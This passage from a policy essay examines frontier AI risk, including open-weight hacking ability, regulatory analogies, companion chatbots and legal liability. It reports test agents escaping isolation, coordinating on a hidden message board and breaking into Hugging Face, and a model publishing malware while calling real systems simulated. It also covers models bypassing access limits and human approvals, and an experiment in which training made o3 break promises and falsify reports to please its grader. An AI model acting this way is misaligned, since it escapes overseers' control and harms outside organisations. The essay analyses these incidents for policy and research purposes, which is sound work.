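The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But without them, the model would have improved on its predecessor by 57.2 percentage points, and removing the material reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. The most likely explanation is that most of the hacking ability came from general skill at programming and solving problems. A model that can find the cause of a crash in a large program can also find a flaw that lets an intruder in. The released version scored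 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost as high as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

By the separability test, hacking looks hard to remove from a model that programs well. One experiment cannot establish that, because Moonshot chose how much material to remove, and a more thorough removal might have worked better. Constantin does not give a coding score for the version without the cuts, so it is also unknown how much useful ability the model lost. The result may not carry over to biology, where an attacker depends more on specific facts about particular organisms. Removing those facts might reduce the danger more and harm the model's other skills less.

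The score also does not measure harm. Criminals could still download DeepSeek's model, which was stronger for hacking, so Moonshot's restraint made little difference to what they could use. Someone with enough money and expertise could also train Moonshot's released model further on the missing material.

### Why open weights weaken vetted access

Anthropic can restrict access to Mythos, much as a laboratory restricts access to its pathogens, because the model runs on computers that the company or its partners control. But nobody can block access to a model that people have already downloaded, and its developer cannot recall it. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's built-in restrictions by training it a little more.

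British and American government testers examined the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the closed models that were best at hacking.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws it could use to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
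| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The testers had switched off the closed American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore overstates the closed models' advantage to an ordinary criminal, who might get more help from a weaker model if the stronger ones refuse. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it, but a human expert would still need about twenty hours to complete the attack.

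Open models also catch up with closed ones quickly. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months on cyber in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), a week before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. On general ability, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December.

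Open models may be catching up partly by learning from closed ones. In **distillation**, a developer trains one model on another's answers, sometimes collecting them through thousands of fake accounts. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of using Fable's answers to improve Kimi K3. If he is right, some of a closed model's abilities can reappear in a model that anyone can download, even if the closed model's developer screens its customers carefully.

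Vetted access delays misuse by some months but probably does not prevent it. The delay is useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can use Mythos to find and repair flaws before a comparable open model appears. It is less useful in biology, because a few months is not enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against a disease that nobody has seen yet.

Governments could try to ban the release of the most dangerous weights, but open models let researchers study how AI works and let companies keep private data on their own machines. A ban in one country also would not stop foreign developers from publishing weights, and the same problem defeated American encryption controls.

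### Pathogens or encryption

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is compatible with more than one policy. Dangerous pathogens and encryption are both dual-use, but governments kept tight control of pathogens and largely gave up controlling encryption.

The United States has already tried both approaches on the same model. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Since then it has worked with Anthropic on a verification programme for life scientists, which is closer to the rules for select agents. That approach is more precise, but a vetted user can still turn out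 to be the attacker, as the anthrax letters probably showed.

A closed model is fairly similar to a pathogen laboratory, because a small number of known companies hold the dangerous material and officials can inspect them. Klyman and Piliero suggest that developers should have to assess risks before release, as scientists do for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. An open model is more like published encryption code. But a downloadable model that could help someone start an epidemic would be as easy to copy as encryption code and could lead to as many deaths as a pathogen, and neither precedent deals with that combination.

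### Regulating AI like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from AI's many uses. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which are general-purpose technologies. People who call a technology dual-use usually identify a few dangerous capabilities and ask who should have them. On the general-purpose view, the uses are too varied to control at the source, so governments should regulate what people do with AI, just as they regulate electricity through rules on wiring, appliances and workplaces.

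The view depends on the claim that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them, and they argue that the later stages take decades. Nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, electric motors had not noticeably raised productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty systems for predicting people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods.

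If AI spreads this slowly, regulators have time to deal with each use as it appears. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, American regulators introduced rules that pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic controls on models would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

The capabilities of 2026 do not refute this, because the essay allows for sudden improvements in AI methods and predicts slow economic effects. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in thirty hours, but neither achievement shows how fast hospitals or factories will change. Mythos 5.1's protein work also fits the essay's point that experiments limit the speed of discovery. Nearly half of its designs attached to their targets,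 compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent, but laboratories still had to make and test them.

Other evidence from 2026 is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They thought that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic is probably one of the fastest adopters, so the figure is weak evidence about the average firm, but it does measure real work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, whereas the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate happened during testing.

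Misuse is a bigger problem for the electricity comparison because criminals do not have to wait for institutions to change. A hospital needs new procedures, training and legal advice before it can rely on a model, while someone who wants to break into its network only has to download one. Slow adoption could make misuse more harmful if the hospital takes years to use AI for defence and attackers use it immediately.

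Rules on use work best on organisations that can lose a licence or pay a fine. They could have made Epic test its sepsis tool properly, but a criminal gang is already breaking the law and will ignore another rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's main defence against catastrophic risks is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Hospitals can keep backups, software companies can repair flaws faster, and DNA suppliers can screen their orders. These measures cost money, but they would help whether or not governments also restrict models.

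## The case that frontier AI is harmful by nature

Protecting society from criminals would not be enough if the most advanced AI were dangerous even in the hands of careful people with good intentions. Some researchers argue that it soon will be. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI companies aim to build systems more capable than people at most tasks.
2. Nobody has a method that reliably makes such systems do what their builders intend.
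3. The danger therefore remains when builders are careful and people use the systems as intended.
4. Building such systems is therefore intrinsically dangerous.

### Two proposals to stop

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is the best-known call for a ban on superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It says that many leading companies want to build such AI within a decade. For example, Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning its aim towards superintelligence, and Meta named a laboratory after it that summer. The statement calls for a prohibition until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that companies can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

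The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement is too short to explain why control is so difficult.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to autonomy rather than capability. They sort AI systems into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a program only displays the model's answer. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the top level, which they would rule out, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits people set in advance.

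"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" reviews research and products on the market to assess how each level of autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. It concludes that risks to people grow as users give up control, because errors build up over many steps and nobody checks each one. It finds no clear benefit from full autonomy. As a warning, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only human cross-checking exposed the error. But the paper does not measure how often AI agents cause harm.

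### Break-ins during testing

Mitchell and her co-authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got around that restriction and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They took limited private data and some credentials from Hugging Face and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. An independent review by METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*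 (2026).

No person told the agents to do this. They were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents continued for days after finding the correct answer, because they had read online that the test also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version did not, so the extra effort did not improve their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

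Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode with clearer evidence, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

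These incidents support the argument less than they first appear to, because the builders made mistakes. OpenAI staff had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant it was. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the exercises would have prevented its incidents. Under the perfect-use test, faulty isolation is a defect and the harm it allows is incidental.

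Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Faulty isolation cannot explain this, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests. However, the exercise was far from ordinary use, since it tested hacking with the usual safeguards switched off.

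Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers more routine work. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. So far, the serious intrusions have come from hacking tests, and those from more ordinary work have been minor. If the argument is right, ordinary use will also cause serious harm, but these incidents do not show that.

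### An experiment on reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning may be one reason training produces the behaviour seen in these incidents. An automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers want the model to learn the task, but it could instead learn to satisfy the grader. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

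In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

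Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 attempts in each case.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finished tasks | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

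A model that reliably followed its developers' wishes would have kept the promise more often when the leaders wanted honesty. The late version kept it less often and followed the grader instead. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

The tests also covered trivial matters, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence generally grew during training. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders, changed much less, which suggests that training had not simply made the model more responsive to any authority. The grader's influence clearly increased on two of the four main tests, but the increase was small or uncertain on the other two.

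Højmark and colleagues think this tendency could be hard to remove. Developers usually try to remove a bad habit by training the model on more varied tasks until the habit lowers its score. But a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward loses no points, so the training doesn't correct the habit. OpenAI's investigation found a related trend in a newer model. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

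The experiment covers one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. OpenAI had not yet applied safety training to these versions of o3, so the experiment cannot show how much of the tendency such training would remove. But it does show that ordinary training can unintentionally make a model's honesty depend on what earns a good score.

### Whether the flaw is unsolved or inherent

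Critics of the harmful-by-nature argument say that the dangers of frontier AI come from unsolved engineering problems, not from the nature of the technology. Steam boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, until engineers learned to build them properly and inspectors learned to check them, and few people now think boilers are harmful by nature.

There is some evidence of similar progress in AI. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Adding more safety-related exercises to training also made models less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. In earlier experiments, models from several companies had resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, and a post on Anthropic's alignment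 blog reports substantial progress on those tests.

But 30 per cent is still high. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one. Anthropic's checks before release also did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave so badly, and the company calls the field "unsettled science". Even very low failure rates could matter, because companies run many copies of each model. If a model did something seriously harmful in one task in a million and carried out 50 million tasks a day, it would do so 50 times a day.

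The comparison with boilers is least convincing for the systems that worry the signatories most. Engineers could examine the wreckage of a boiler and build a better one, but people might not get a second attempt if a system more capable than they are escaped their control. This strengthens the case for caution, but it does not prove that the problem can never be solved. The Statement on Superintelligence does not claim this either, since its prohibition would end once scientists agreed on a solution.

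### Narrow systems, limited damage and large benefits

Many AI systems do not have this flaw. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists around the world and cannot decide to break into a database. The claim that AI is harmful by nature is therefore too broad. The Future of Life Institute similarly distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools that could help solve pressing problems.

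The exception suggests that people could have many of AI's benefits without the most dangerous systems. Autonomy also looks easier to separate from a model than hacking skill does, since a developer can require human approval for risky steps without retraining the model. But approvals slow the work, and a company that removes them can sell a faster product. People who approve hundreds of steps a day may also stop reading them. And the approach fails if the model sometimes bypasses the approvals, as Fable 5.1 did.

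Another objection is that AI agents have so far done little damage. None of the break-ins is known to have injured anyone, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other activity and found no further incidents as serious as its four. Calling both AI and tobacco intrinsically harmful puts predicted harm in the same category as an established death toll.

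Supporters of a ban reply that they are describing a hazard, and that waiting for a death toll makes sense only if people can still respond after the first disaster. That is reasonable, but it means their case against superintelligence has to rely on smaller failures in weaker systems and on reasoning about what happens as capability grows, whereas Doll and Hill could count lung cancer cases when they studied smoking. A government can act on such evidence, as it does when it restricts research on pandemic viruses, but it should be less confident than it is about cigarettes.

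AI's benefits are also far greater than tobacco's. Mathematicians, programmers and drug designers already rely on it, and a superintelligent system might cure diseases that people cannot. Petrol is a better comparison, because it does intrinsic harm and governments tolerate it for its benefits. But most of AI's known benefits come from existing models, which the statement would leave alone. The relevant comparison is between the extra good that superintelligence would do, possibly including a cure for cancer, and the extra danger it would bring, possibly including human extinction. A carbon tax works because the damage from each tonne is limited and the government can put a price on it, and neither is true of extinction.

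### Whether "unsafe with present knowledge" is enough

Harm is intrinsic when it comes from a properly made product, so the classification depends on what "properly made" means. The harm from an AI system that disobeys its builders is intrinsic if "properly made" means made as well as anyone can make it today, but incidental if it means free of every flaw that anyone might ever learn to fix.

The old rabies vaccine supports judging a technology by the methods available today, because doctors had to regard the injuries it caused as part of the vaccine until a better method arrived. Legislators likewise have to regulate the systems that companies can build now, since a safer method that might exist in 2040 protects nobody before then. Calling the problem a defect also implies that the builder can be left to fix it, which is a poor assumption if no builder knows how.

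There are two good arguments against this approach. First, "intrinsic" sounds permanent, and laws often outlast the knowledge behind them. Second, the restrictions can block the research that would justify lifting them, as critics of Schedule I drug rules complain. Researchers can do some of the work on weaker systems, as the experiment with o3 shows, but a control method that works on o3 might fail on a far more capable system, and a ban would prevent anyone from testing it there. The Statement on Superintelligence also does not specify who, or how many people, would have to agree for there to be a scientific consensus.

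The early rules on recombinant DNA avoided this trap by letting most experiments continue under containment. The 2026 break-ins suggest that advanced AI will be harder to contain, since the agents escaped from test environments.

Some scholars want courts to treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. On balance, a law made now can reasonably treat the danger of systems well beyond today's as intrinsic, as long as it also requires regular reviews of the evidence. For models already on sale, the evidence fits a serious defect better than an intrinsic danger. Their worst behaviour varies considerably between versions and has mostly appeared when testers removed safeguards or made mistakes. Neither label determines how strict the law should be, since the law protected the rabies vaccine despite its intrinsic harm.

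### Companion chatbots

Some critics make a narrower argument that does not depend on superintelligence or loss of control. They argue that companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or romantic partners, harm their users by design, as cigarettes do. Mitchell and colleagues list addiction and overreliance among the risks of humanlike systems but offer no data. Other researchers have since tried to measure these risks.

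In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation. At the end, people who had used it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Random assignment can properly measure the effects of the versions themselves, and those effects were mixed. The study had no group that went without a chatbot.

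Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran larger randomised trials, also published in 2025, with 3,532 people. They varied how much a model encouraged a relationship with the user, and moderate levels produced the most attachment. After a month of use, people showed signs of still wanting the chatbot, but the researchers found no benefit to their psychological or social health. This is the closest parallel to smoking, because the desire continued without a lasting benefit. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found a short-term benefit. In their experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and the effect appeared repeatedly over a week.

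Severe dependence seems to be rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that fewer than one in a thousand of about 1.5 million Claude conversations showed severe attachment. By contrast, about two-thirds of people who try a cigarette go on to smoke daily, at least for a time. But OpenAI had 800 million weekly users, so its figure amounts to about 1.2 million people. Both figures come from general-purpose chatbots, and the rate is probably higher on apps that sell companionship.

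The best evidence about design comes from another study by De Freitas and colleagues, who examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. On five of the apps, more than a third of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because people were curious or angry rather than enjoying themselves. The multiple is probably so large because few people keep typing after an ordinary goodbye.

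The sixth app, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion chatbot can work without them, just as Barbara Izzarelli's cigarettes could have been made without the extra tar. A regulator could ban manipulative farewells and leave the apps on sale, while courts deal with the lawsuits that some users' families have brought. Attachment is harder to remove, because it is much of what customers are paying for. The dispute over whether it counts as a serious harm is much like the one over nicotine pouches.

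## Who pays when frontier AI causes harm

The families now suing chatbot companies have to fit a new kind of injury into old legal categories. A business would face the same problem if an AI agent broke into its computers. American courts could treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, an ordinary activity that requires reasonable care, or a product. The category affects what a victim has to prove and can determine whether anyone has to pay for the harm.

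Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking ability, and the agent escapes the test environment, breaks into an unconnected company's systems and copies some files, although nobody told it to. The company's machines still work, but it spends $2 million investigating the break-in and replacing its passwords. The cost is invented, but OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face. A legal case may follow, since more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about that break-in, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

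As the law stood in December 2026, the hacked company would probably have to bear the $2 million itself, whichever category a court chose.

| Legal category | What the company must prove | Main obstacle | What would make the developer pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The test belongs in this category and caused the loss | The category has covered physical harm | Extending it to financial loss |
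| Negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused the loss | There is usually no duty to prevent purely financial loss | A new duty covering AI agents that act like criminals |
| Product, United States | The agent was a defective product and caused the loss | The developer had not sold or distributed it | Extending product law to internal tests |
| Product, European Union | The same, with some help from presumptions | Only individuals can claim | New legislation |

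### An abnormally dangerous activity

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI like blasting or keeping a tiger, so the hacked company would not have to prove carelessness. Frontier AI would have to meet both of the Third Restatement's conditions to qualify for this treatment.

Weil, a law professor, thinks training a frontier model is clearly uncommon, because only a few organisations have enough computing power to do it. Millions of people use chatbots, but they don't train them, just as drivers use tunnels without blasting them. It is more debatable whether training stays highly risky despite reasonable care. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what their builders intend, so a developer can follow every recognised precaution and still release a dangerous model.

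In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) applies the same reasoning to the summer's break-ins. AI companies say their models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards are imperfect, which amounts to admitting a risk that care cannot remove. He suggests that a victim might collect full damages from either the company using the model or the one hosting it. But the OpenAI case fits his argument less well than he thinks, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and its staff had missed warning signs. Judge Posner refused to apply strict liability to the leaking tank car because ordinary care would have prevented the leak, and a court could say the same about OpenAI's test.

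Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would change the Second Restatement's six-factor test for abnormally dangerous activities. She applies the test to a tool that selects patients for extra care and that favoured white patients over Black ones. She thinks the tool arguably qualifies, but she would drop the factors on common usage and location to make the test fit AI better. Strict liability could then apply to AI tools already in wide use, and not only to the few companies that build frontier models.

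Even if a court accepted one of these arguments, the hacked company might lose. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten injury and property damage, not data theft or financial loss. Henson also limits her proposal to harm to people, land and personal property. The company in the example still has its files and machines. It would have a much stronger case if the agent had shut down equipment and injured someone. Porcaro thinks that courts could extend the rule, especially to cyberattacks with physical effects, and that state legislatures could also act.

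### The case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a detailed reply to these proposals, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should remain the main basis for suing AI developers because strict liability for misuse would cover too many cases. If a chatbot taught programming so well that a beginner learned to break into a digital wallet, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. If a university carelessly adapted a model for diagnosing rare diseases, the original developer would be liable as well as the university. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every misuse because the model has so many uses, whereas the maker of a self-driving car only has to foresee what can go wrong on a road. This also makes the risk of misuse hard to insure.

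Strict liability would also make developers pay for all the harm they cause, though they earn only part of the value they create. Suppose, with invented figures, that each answer about safe doses of a medicine earns the developer 1 cent and saves the user $2 in time and worry. It also causes an average of 10 cents of harm, because a few people use the information to hurt themselves. Under strict liability, the developer would lose 9 cents on each answer, so it would train the model to refuse, even though each answer does $1.90 more good than harm. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if giving the answer was reasonable.

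Weil expects customers to pay higher prices if the benefits exceed the risks, and proposes that governments subsidise benefits that developers cannot charge for. Higher prices work poorly when subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy has a similar weakness, because a developer that receives one still saves money by refusing to answer a question.

Courts could instead limit strict liability to exceptionally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that they could draw the line. An agent that autonomously attacks power stations is plainly dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in complicated code is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods, such as dynamite, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. And as more developers catch up, including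 foreign ones, such capabilities may become common.

### Harm that no precaution would have prevented

Weil's best reply is that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When a driver hits someone with a large car, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have built the model at all. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some harm will come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". The victim then couldn't identify any precaution the developer should have taken.

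Ramakrishnan argues that going ahead with an activity can itself be careless. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, a judge said that people should not play cricket where doing so creates a substantial risk. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. Such a defence might lead jurors to ask why the company had released the model.

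The cricket club won its case, however, because balls so rarely left the ground. AI developers can also offer a more attractive defence, that they tested carefully. If a jury believes them, the victim gets nothing under a negligence rule, whereas under Weil's rule the developer still pays. The choice between the rules therefore matters most when a careful developer's model does something nobody expected.

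### A malfunction doctrine

Carelessness can be expensive to prove because few people outside the leading companies fully understand frontier models, and many of those who do used to work for the companies or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a **malfunction doctrine**, under which a victim who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way can take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts might ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or whether it violated clear expectations about safety. The doctrine would cover a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide, but not one that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

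Courts already draw similar inferences. Law professor Anat Lior, quoted by Axios, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault without examining the software. Under the malfunction doctrine, the developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. A stronger version of the doctrine would require the developer to prove that it had.

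Breaking into a computer system is a crime when a person does it deliberately, so the hacked company could use the doctrine to show carelessness. A California law also stops the developer from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But the hacked company would still face the general rule that people have no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Other parts of injury law have similar gaps. In 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged its computers.

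Ramakrishnan discusses a case much like the example, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database and the company has to spend money protecting itself. He wants courts to recognise that developers have a duty to take care that AI agents do not commit what would be crimes or serious intentional wrongs if people did them. In support, he cites developers' public promises to guard against such behaviour, as well as a New York decision that let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible. Under such a duty, the developer would owe the $2 million unless the jury found that it had been careful enough.

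### How liability can discourage the search for risks

Ramakrishnan also argues that, under any liability rule, a developer that looks for a danger and finds it creates evidence that it knew, which can lead to punitive damages. For this reason, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to push executives to say less about risks. Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test anyway. The problem is worse for frontier AI because so much of the expertise needed to find its dangers is inside the companies.

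Under strict liability, a developer would pay whether or not it knew of the danger, but punitive damages would still depend on what it knew, and it would have more reason to avoid evidence that its model caused the harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records linking the model to an attack, while a downloaded copy may leave none. A jury deciding a negligence claim can hold the choice of a riskier kind of release against the developer, but that choice doesn't affect whether the developer must pay under strict liability.

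One remedy he suggests is extra damages when a developer has failed to look for a harm or disclose it. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that injury law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks injury law is not enough without regulation in advance, because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

### When a chatbot counts as a product

A product liability claim suits harm from a chatbot better than it suits the hacked company's case, because companies sell chatbots to the public. Product law developed around physical goods, and American courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. In 2023, a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against the companies that run them. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product.

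*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major injury case about a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the chatbot was a product for claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and other judges are free to disagree with the ruling.

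The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch its model a day before Google's. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that Adam had an existing mental illness. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, families were still trying to establish in San Francisco in late 2026 whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits there in October, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

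States are now suing OpenAI too. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). It alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Florida still has to prove those claims. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These states filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

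### The comparison with tobacco

Stan likens these suits to the states' cases against cigarette makers in the 1990s. Florida's description of ChatGPT as a dangerous product fits that comparison, but the families' claims are narrower. The Raines object to particular choices, such as the shortened testing, and do not argue that chatbots are harmful however well a company makes them. They want OpenAI to check users' ages and refuse questions about methods of self-harm. Their case is closer to that of Barbara Izzarelli, who argued that Reynolds had made its cigarettes more dangerous than necessary.

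Cigarette makers escaped liability because buyers knew that smoking was dangerous. Chatbot users have a stronger case on this point, since nobody expects a homework helper to encourage suicide. But causation is harder to prove. Doll and Hill could link smoking to lung cancer by comparing hundreds of patients, while a jury in a suicide case has to decide whether one vulnerable teenager would have lived without the chatbot. The AI industry's public warnings may also be weaker evidence than the tobacco companies' secret memos, because an executive who warns of a global catastrophe has not admitted knowing that a particular chatbot could endanger a child.

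Social media litigation is a closer comparison. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs sued over the design of the apps instead. By June 2026, that approach had produced verdicts worth $375 million, by Stan's count. The chatbot suits also focus on design, and Section 230 is less of an obstacle to them because the company's own model generates the text.

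### The European Union's directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or on a company's servers. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

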